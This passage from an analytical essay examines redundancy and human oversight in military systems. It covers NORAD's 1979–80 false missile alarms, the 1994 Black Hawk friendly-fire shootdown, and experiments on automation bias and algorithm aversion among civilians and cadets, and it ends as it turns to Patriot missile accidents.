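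One problem is common-cause failure, which Sagan calls common-mode error. An extra component may even disable the others. Each new guard, for example, is another insider who might help a thief. Sagan also describes social shirking, where people do less when they think others are covering for them, like the relaxed second checker above. The last problem is overcompensation, where an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks. If a new check halves the accidents per mission but leads commanders to fly twice as many missions, the number of accidents stays the same, though commanders may think the extra flying makes this a fair exchange.

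The article describes these mechanisms but does not settle how large their effects are. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security force and added guards one at a time. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but it cannot show how much real guards shirk, because the programmer sets that amount.

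Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts the warning and adds other harmful effects, including damage to guards' morale. Interviews with guards at American nuclear power plants gave some evidence of these effects after regulators ordered tighter security. But Bunn points out that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. As Sagan acknowledges, they do not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Even the worst pair of checks in the table above is twice as good as a single check. Redundancy makes things worse only if the first checker slackens too, or if the new component causes failures that would not otherwise have happened.

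### False alarms from inside the warning system

The American missile-warning system of the late 1970s seemed to have the right kind of redundancy. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then detected the missile itself. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained to their fellow senators in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that an officer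 outside NORAD could therefore compare a display of NORAD's results with a display of the direct data.

The designers had made the sensors sensitive so that they would not miss a launch, but this also caused false alarms. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conference calls about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They raised four of these to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. None reached the highest level of conference, which includes the president. Two of the four began with real events, a falling rocket body and a Soviet submarine exercise, and the other two began in NORAD's computers.

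On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display falsely showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. NORAD was testing software on its new computer system while the same system handled live warnings, and simulated data from a test scenario got into the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD staff had seen this danger and asked for a separate computer for testing, but could not get the money. Newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. However, investigators could not reproduce the exact failure after months of tests, and NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

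*Machine Failing* cites the alarm as a normal accident because the test data coincided with a brief circuit failure at a ground station. Nobody could reasonably have predicted that coincidence. But NORAD had recognised the risk of testing on a live system and nobody had removed it, so the alarm fits high-reliability theory better.

Direct feeds from the satellites and radars, which were working normally, exposed the error by showing no launches. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the incident in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which a White House aide forwarded with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed signs inconsistent with a real attack. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's nuclear command aircraft,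 without him on board. Brown wrote that nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

A safety feature caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD continuously sent a message to the other posts to check that its lines to them were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve centre's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, though NORAD began to look for the fault.

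At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles and then, seconds later, 200. SAC staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, reports that SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles six minutes after the first display, and that the Pentagon's showed 200 missiles six minutes after that. The Pentagon duty officer called a conference, and the screen there soon listed 220 missiles as having already landed.

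NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route and never showed the false figures. NORAD could therefore give good evidence that there was no attack, but it could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

The alarm procedures then prolonged the incident. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the posts already believed the data were wrong when the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. The officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But a conference at that level triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

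NORAD then added a software trap to catch the error if it came back, and ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to find the source. On 6 June the error came back and the trap missed it. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although everyone now knew that the system could report missiles that did not exist, and took 17 minutes to stand them down. NORAD finally switched to a backup computer that could not produce all the usual displays, but had completely different hardware and software and did not share the fault.

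GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the auditors of the U.S. Congress, blamed faulty procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD gave the line check its own format and installed a screen that showed what it was sending. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers were now told to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the crews. NORAD also got its separate test centre, for $16 million. These sensible repairs addressed known faults but could not cover unknown ones. About eleven weeks before the chip produced its first false missiles, Hartinger had reported "stringent safeguards" against a repeat of the 1979 error. Some years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that the system had gained more redundancy but still produced false events.

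### How well the redundancy worked

Brown thought the 1979 alarm gave considerable reassurance, because redundant warning paths had allowed people to reach the right decision. Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the machines' mistake in the 1980 alarms, and that the country had never been close to nuclear war. In the State Department memo *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) likened the computer to a burglar alarm, in that it plays no direct part in a decision to retaliate.

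They had a good case, because the satellites and radars did not depend on NORAD's computers, so neither the test data nor the chip could corrupt the direct feeds. By the arithmetic, this different kind of check is the better one to add, and it worked each time. The June alarms are the better test, because officers disbelieved the screens within minutes even though the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan a few months earlier and relations were poor.

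The way the chip failed also made the officers' task easier. Hart and Goldwater list three signs that the data was false: the sensors showed nothing, the pattern of missiles made no sense, and different posts saw different numbers. Only the sensor check was part of the system's design. If a fault had sent the same plausible attack to every post, the officers would have had only the sensors to check it against. They would have had less evidence about intercontinental missiles, because the radars that tracked those sent their data only to NORAD. The 1979 scenario was more realistic, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

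According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan objects that the same errors could have ended worse in other circumstances, such as during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. This is plausible, but nobody can say how much worse. Sagan's verdict is more generous than those of some later critics. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a passage from his book in which he grants that the nuclear forces did worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected.

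The bombers show how one safeguard can increase reliance on another. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that warning had since become good enough to keep them on the ground. But bombers on the ground survive only if they take off in time, so SAC had to react to every warning, however unlikely. This resembles Sagan's overcompensation, although here the trade-off was probably worthwhile. Brown noted that starting engines during a false alarm was a much milder step than constantly keeping armed bombers in the air.

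False alarms can also make the people who are supposed to catch them less vigilant. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 incident that such alerts were not rare and that officials had become complacent about them. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data.

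The officers also had several minutes to compare displays and talk to one another, and they could reverse their first precautions. An air-defence crew may have neither advantage.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, several checks failed on the same flight. American, British, French and Turkish forces were enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. The pilots of two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters mistook two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24 "Hinds" and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. According to a later GAO review, the helicopters were carrying officers from all four countries, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* ranks the shootdown as the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War.

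**Shared procedures.** The air tasking order, a daily schedule of flights, should have shown each crew who else would be in the area. It had no detailed information about the helicopters, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, and the fighter pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were flying in the zone they were about to search. A coordination meeting the day before should have filled the gaps. The Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* quotes the chief of staff of the U.S. European Command as saying it was safe to assume that the meeting had taken place as a matter of routine, so the general was relying on a check without knowing whether anyone had carried it out.

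The F-15 pilots queried the helicopters using electronic identification friend or foe equipment but did not get a lasting friendly reply. Aircraft were supposed to use one code over Turkey and another over the no-fly zone. The Black Hawks were still sending the Turkish code because the Army crews did not know about the second one. The encrypted mode gave the lead pilot a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. The pilots believed that no friendly helicopters were nearby, and the lack of a lasting reply seemed to confirm this, although it was weak evidence.

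An airborne warning and control aircraft (AWACS) was directing the F-15 fighters and tracking the helicopters by radar. One controller handled aircraft on their way into the zone and another handled those inside it. The helicopters had entered the zone but stayed on the first controller's radio frequency, so their crews could not hear the fighter pilots. As the F-15s closed in, intermittent identification signals and friendly helicopter symbols appeared on the controllers' screens, according to the reference article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. The controller told the F-15 pilots only that he too had a radar contact at that position. Several people aboard the AWACS had part of the evidence that the helicopters were friendly, but none of them warned the pilots.

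The lead pilot flew past the helicopters at high speed and had a few seconds to identify them by eye. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made their outline more like a Hind's. The lead pilot reported two Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman replied that he could see two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds. The wingman's check therefore added almost nothing, and each pilot could believe that the other had made the identification.

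Scott Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, explained the shootdown at several levels. The pilots saw what they expected to see, the AWACS crew left responsibility spread among its members, and the Army and the Air Force had never properly combined their operations. These accounts explain each failure separately. To explain why the failures occurred together, Snook proposed *practical drift*, in which local practice gradually departs from written procedure.

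Drift begins with rules that planners write for the whole operation, on the assumption that the units' work will be tightly coupled. On most days it is not, so a rule slows a unit down and seems to prevent nothing, and the unit adapts it to suit the job. Newcomers learn the adapted version as the normal one. Each unit knows about its own changes but assumes that the others still follow the original rules. This does no harm until their work suddenly becomes tightly coupled.

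Over Iraq, the written rule required fighters to search the zone before any other aircraft entered, but Army helicopters had started flying in earlier because their work required it. The fighter pilots relied on the rule and concluded that an aircraft ahead of them was unlikely to be friendly. The wrong identification code and the separate radio frequencies arose in similar ways. Each arrangement worked for the people who used it, but together they removed most of the chances to correct the pilots' mistake.

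Practical drift is a common-cause failure in an organisation. The tasking order, the codes, the radio plan and the division of labour on the AWACS all depended on the Army and the Air Force following the same plan, so these apparently separate safeguards weakened together once the two services drifted apart. The missile-warning officers had sensors that worked whether or not anyone had followed a plan. The nearest equivalent over Iraq was the pilots' own eyesight, but their expectations influenced what they saw. In 2003, commanders of Patriot batteries relied on another procedural safeguard, an order to keep launchers on standby, which also failed.

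In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents*, Leveson, Allen and Storey describe the same shootdown as a loss of control over safety at each level, from the pilots up to the command. Their account is compatible with Snook's, but his makes the drift look natural, almost blameless, while theirs focuses on the people whose job was to notice it. A headquarters that regularly compared the rules with what crews did could have found that the helicopters were entering the zone early.

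The evidence has weaknesses. After a serious accident, the Air Force usually holds a safety investigation in which witnesses have immunity from prosecution. It did not hold one in this case, so much of the testimony came from people with reason to be careful about what they admitted. Snook also worked backwards from a single disaster, but most units probably drift from their written procedures, usually without harm and sometimes for the better, as the informal networks on carrier decks suggest. A stronger test would be to record, before anything goes wrong, what each unit does and what the others believe it does, and then see whether the operations with the widest gaps have more accidents or close calls.

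## Experiments on people who supervise or take advice from machines

A human check on a weapon is useful only if the person catches the machine's mistakes. Accident reports cannot show how often people do this, because nobody investigates when an operator corrects a wrong label. Psychologists can measure it in a laboratory. They give volunteers a display to watch or an adviser that is sometimes wrong, choose in advance when the errors will occur, and count how many the volunteers miss. These experiments are limited because the volunteers know that no lives depend on their decisions.

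### The founding studies

During the Second World War, British airmen on long anti-submarine patrols missed more radar contacts as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped two steps. Volunteers watched it for two hours and were asked to signal each double jump. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they caught clearly fewer after the first half hour. The task needed no skill and the volunteers knew what to look for, so the decline came from watching for a long time.

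In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation makes the operator's job harder. A designer who distrusts operators and automates as much as possible still leaves them two jobs: monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Mackworth's work suggests that people cannot monitor for long. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and it usually happens when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which people learn as they go when they run it by hand.

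Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information than a person, or weigh it faster, a person cannot repeat the reasoning in time to check it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training. If so, an armed force that buys automation to save on training may need to spend more on training instead. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but later experiments tested parts of it.

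Hawley and colleagues divide the problems of air-defence supervisors into loss of skill and loss of *situational awareness*. They take the second term from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides it into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that did varying amounts of the work. When the system failed, people who had let it do everything understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. The experiment lasted one session, which is too short for skills to fade much, so loss of awareness can probably slow people down without much loss of skill.

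Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people respond when the machine also gives advice. In 1996 they described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the machine's answer as a shortcut and stop looking for themselves. They and Mark Burdick published a test of this in 1999, using a simple flight simulation. Some volunteers had a computer that monitored the gauges and signalled when to act, while others had only the gauges. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always right.

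Volunteers with the computer tended to miss events that it failed to announce, which Skitka and Mosier called *errors of omission*. The volunteers also made *errors of commission*, in which they followed an instruction that their gauges contradicted. The group without a computer did better on the monitoring task. An air-defence operator commits an omission error by failing to question a track that the system has not flagged, and a commission error by authorising a shot at a friendly aircraft because the system has labelled it hostile.

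In later research on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some people watch an algorithm make forecasts, including wrong ones, and then asked whether they would rather rely on it or on a person. Those who had seen it at work were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Such aversion can be as dangerous as automation bias. The American crew that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 misread data that their own system had reported correctly. Algorithm aversion also makes training harder, because teaching people to distrust a system may reduce automation bias but make them reject correct output.

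### Nine thousand people and an unknown aircraft

Most early experiments on automation bias used small groups of Americans, and few had a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used a short guide to aircraft features to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features hidden. After answering, they received advice and could change their answer.

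Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong, regardless of the adviser's record. In a control condition, people received no advice and kept their first answer.

People changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice. Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how this varied with a person's background in AI, which they scored from quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching after advice from an algorithm. This rose to 25 per cent further up the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their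 understanding of it. But scores were low overall and switching peaked near the average, so the people who relied most on the algorithm were ordinary members of the public rather than unusually ignorant ones.

The result is clearer evidence of reliance than of bias, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, including switches to a correct answer. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has passed extensive tests. Participants seem to have understood this, since those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after advice from an algorithm, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

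The results for people who did badly during practice are better evidence that knowledge helps. In this group, those who knew more about AI made better use of the algorithm's corrections, and accuracy rose from around 50 per cent among those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

### West Point cadets and civilians

The survey's respondents were not soldiers. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, a careful person could check the answer against the guide. To look for bias, they used only those rounds, and only when the advice came from an algorithm.

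The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The paper gives two sets of figures for this, which differ because they are shares of different totals.

| Measure | Share of which trials | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to match wrong advice | All easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong (516 for cadets, 1,592 for civilians) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
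| Did not switch after correct advice | The same trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of switching to match wrong advice | Only the easier trials with wrong AI advice (870 for both groups together) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures in the top row are low because about half of those trials had correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. The bottom row leaves out the trials with correct advice, so its figures are about twice as high. They come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The bottom row is more useful to a commander because it shows how often an officer goes along with the machine when it is wrong. The margins are wide because the cadets made only 20 such errors. The estimated range for the true rate is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians.

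The middle row is harder to interpret because it may include people who agreed with the algorithm from the start. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets rejected correct advice as often as civilians did. If half the advice was correct, 44 per cent of all trials is nearly nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice. The cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, and someone whose first answer is already right has no reason to switch. The count therefore seems to include many people who already agreed with the algorithm. If so, true aversion was much lower than 44 per cent in both groups, and they may have differed after all.

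Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The civilians got just 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, so the cadets probably started with more correct answers that wrong advice could change. They still changed fewer of them, which strengthens the finding on bias.

The reason they did so is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and on high-stakes decisions probably helped, but they say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but in the model, background in AI, attitudes towards it and practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey. Even so, the difference between the groups remained after the model allowed for knowledge of AI, which weakens the case that lessons about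 AI explain it.

The cadets and civilians also differed in ways unrelated to training. The cadets all attended West Point, a selective American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians. The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI widely discussed. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, which is fair, but willingness to take a machine's advice might. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, for which they earned a small amount of course credit.

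The test also left out much of what makes supervision hard. It took a median of 12 minutes, each cadet worked alone, and nothing depended on the result. Nobody could make an omission error, because people without advice had no chance to revise their answers. Defense One (2026) reported that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI. The study did not test that claim, because nobody measured the same cadets before and after their training.

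Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when they were told the adviser had passed extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and it would be a sensible habit in a real unit. But the cadets were relying on a description, and the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. An officer with this habit therefore depends on the honesty of whoever certified the system.

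### What people can see for themselves

Other experiments have produced much stronger and much weaker effects. At one extreme, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, players saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the player had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the player answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

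When the robot disagreed, players reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 people). When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Players in the first experiment were right 72.1 per cent of the time before advice, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. In the second experiment it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. One would expect accuracy to fall when people who are mostly right follow random advice, because most of the disagreements will be with correct answers.

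The players had been reminded that errors could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference to their decisions. A plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box changed nearly as many minds as a talking humanoid (65.1 per cent against 67.9 per cent), so removing the human features from a military display would probably do little to reduce overtrust.

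*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The cadets watched short films as if through the camera of a remote-controlled gun. A stranger approached friendly troops with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet had to shoot or hold fire. To simulate AI advice, some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a measurable effect on how often the cadets made the right choice.

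These cadets seem to have ignored good advice as well as bad, so the result offers little reassurance about trained officers. In one set of films, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. A correct label could have helped them there, but it made no detectable difference. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

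Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets discounted the labels because the briefing had warned them of possible errors. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's players heard a similar warning from the robot and still deferred to it. The difference probably has more to do with what each group could see. The cadets could see the stranger for about 20 seconds, while the players had to rely on a fading memory of a symbol. Players who deferred to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer than those who did not (49 against 66 out of 100). Neither Holbrook's university students nor the online sample were soldiers, which may also matter, but the aircraft surveys also suggest that visibility made a difference. In the larger one, people switched more often in the rounds that hid more of the aircraft.

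An air-defence operator at a radar console is closer to Holbrook's players than to the Australian cadets, because the console shows a track and a label and the operator cannot look at the aircraft. Holbrook and colleagues warn that their game does not resemble real military procedures, so their percentages do not show how often a real crew would give way. But the difference between the two experiments suggests that people resist a wrong label mainly when they have evidence of their own.

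### Machine advice and human advice

Some of what looks like trust in machines may be ordinary willingness to take advice. Holbrook's experiment had no human adviser for comparison. Studies that include one mostly find that the differences between human and machine advisers are small or depend on the circumstances. In the nine-country survey, people switched their answers most often when advised by a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

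In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot or a person as their assistant. They did this for three months so that a relationship could develop. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant losing more civilians, and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed all the civilians. About half of the cadets changed their answer, 20 of 41 with the robot and 10 of 21 with the human. The assistant then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

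The near-identical rates suggest that the robot's advice influenced the cadets about as much as a person's did, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The experiment cannot show automation bias, because the dilemma has no correct answer. Being asked the same question three times may also have prompted some cadets to reconsider. Still, cadets changed their view of how many civilians should die after reading a short recommendation, and most changed it again after reading another.

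By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. They approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The study's abstract, as reproduced in security writer Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". The gap disappeared when participants saw more of the data behind a recommendation.

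This is the largest experiment of its kind on serving personnel, and it counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the computer proposes. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, criticises legal scholars, with some justification, for repeating that assumption without testing it. But preferring a human source is a mistake only if the software is at least as accurate, and a lower approval rate for software does not measure how many bad targets people approved from either source. Shereshevsky calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations. People who know that researchers are watching may also take more care over an imaginary strike than they would over a real one after approving strikes had become routine.

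If the extra detail let people check the target, their greater willingness to approve strikes was justified. If it only made the recommendation look well founded, they would have become more willing to approve bad strikes too. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, and that the most effective designs push people to verify the output independently.

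### What officers say they trust

Senior officers have little time for experiments, so attitude surveys are easier to run with them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read descriptions of hypothetical AI systems used in a large war against a comparable enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including precision, autonomy, casualties and regulation. This method, called a *conjoint* experiment, shows how much each feature matters when people have to weigh them all at once.

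On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 where deaths were highest. Officers also trusted systems more when the systems were under international regulation or used for tasks other than strikes. Whether China or Russia had the same technology made little difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

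Lushenko presents these as findings about strategic decisions, but the officers read about "a new AI-enabled military technology" in the hands of Army forces, which sounds more like a weapon than an adviser to generals. The officers also answered on paper and without time pressure, so their answers show what they think they should trust, which may be a poor guide to what they do at a console. The West Point cadets scored almost the same as civilians on a general index of trust in AI, 0.61 against 0.59, yet followed wrong advice from an AI about half as often.

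### Why rare errors are hard to catch

A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Psychology and simple probability both help explain the difference.

Suppose an operator judges each track independently of the computer and is wrong 1 time in 20. Suppose also that friends and enemies are equally common and equally easy to mistake for each other. The table shows what happens over 10,000 tracks as the computer improves.

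| Computer's error rate | Disagreements in which the computer is wrong | Disagreements in which the operator is wrong | Chance that the computer is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | About 500 | 98% |

An operator who disagrees with the worst computer should usually trust their own judgment, but one who disagrees with the best computer will be wrong about fifty times for every time they are right. A rational operator who only wants to label as many tracks correctly as possible should therefore always defer to the best computer, and will then catch none of its errors, even while paying full attention.

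Whether an operator should defer to the computer depends on how bad each mistake would be. With the best computer in the table, an operator who thinks a track the computer labels hostile is friendly should still hold fire if shooting down a friend would be more than about fifty times as bad as letting an enemy through. That may well be true for a lone aircraft far from anything it could attack, but it probably isn't for a ballistic missile heading for a city. Under rules that leave the decision to their judgment, operators have to work out this trade-off in seconds.

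Experience then adds to the problem, because a run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels. *The Development of Overtrust*, a study of how people come to rely on robots, compares them to a mother who concludes that unboiled tap water is safe for babies because she has raised four children on it. An operator who has seen 300 correct labels in a row can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 1 in 100. Patriot crews could base their trust on long runs of uneventful duty, and in combat an operator may never learn whether a label was correct.

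Rare errors also bring back the problems that Mackworth and Bainbridge described. An operator who sees one wrong label in a thousand tracks spends nearly all the watch confirming correct ones, which is close to the conditions in which vigilance fails. The operator also gets almost no practice at spotting errors.

More accurate automation can let fewer errors through even when operators catch fewer of them. A computer that errs on 1 track in 1,000, with an operator who catches none of the errors, lets through 1 error per 1,000 tracks, whereas one that errs on 1 track in 10, with an operator who catches 90% of the errors, lets through 10. But a commander who assumes that operators will correct the more accurate computer at the old rate will overestimate how safe the two are together.

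### What training has been shown to change

People may miss a machine's errors partly because they have never seen any, so trainers can show them some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who were only told that it might fail. Even the more careful group did not check everything. Because the researchers controlled who received which training, this small civilian experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the much larger comparison of cadets with civilians.

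Warnings alone have had little reliable effect, as Holbrook's trusting players and the indifferent Australian cadets showed. Changing the procedure may work better. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which steps that made people think before accepting a machine's suggestion reduced overtrust. An air-defence version might require the operator to classify a track before seeing the computer's label. That would preserve an independent judgment, but it would take seconds that a crew may not have.

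The evidence for other kinds of training is thin. The cadets' results could reflect a benefit from military education, but they could equally reflect West Point choosing people who stick to their answers. Nobody has shown that teaching soldiers how AI works reduces their errors, although governments increasingly ask for such training. These experiments also do not show that training can make people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice too. A unit could test this by slipping both correct and incorrect labels into its exercises and scoring how its crews respond to each.

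The participants in these studies of advice were also fresh, knew that a decision was coming and usually worked alone. An air-defence crew may wait months before it has to decide anything, and each member may assume that someone else has checked the label. Armed forces could reproduce some of this in simulators if they were willing to run long, dull exercises.

Some reliance on machines comes from procedures rather than operator bias. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who approved those procedures made the mistake. An operator who has learned to question the computer but has orders to follow it will make the same error as one who never doubted it.

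## Patriot missile accidents in 1991 and 2003

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Army encouraged its Patriot crews to defer to the computer. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the weapon to its users, Hawley reported that Patriot's culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In the first weeks of the war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia had failed to fire at an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers.

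### An automatic mode for a different war

Patriot's automatic mode inherited its logic from Safeguard, an anti-missile system whose computer ran most of the engagement once an operator authorised it. That was reasonable for Safeguard because it intercepted missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot operates in airspace that friendly aircraft also use, so the same approach risks shooting them down.

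The Army kept the mode because it was available and might help in a Cold War emergency. But according to Hawley, it had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence an engagement without taking it over completely. Crews mostly had to choose between leaving an engagement to the computer and doing much more of the work themselves.

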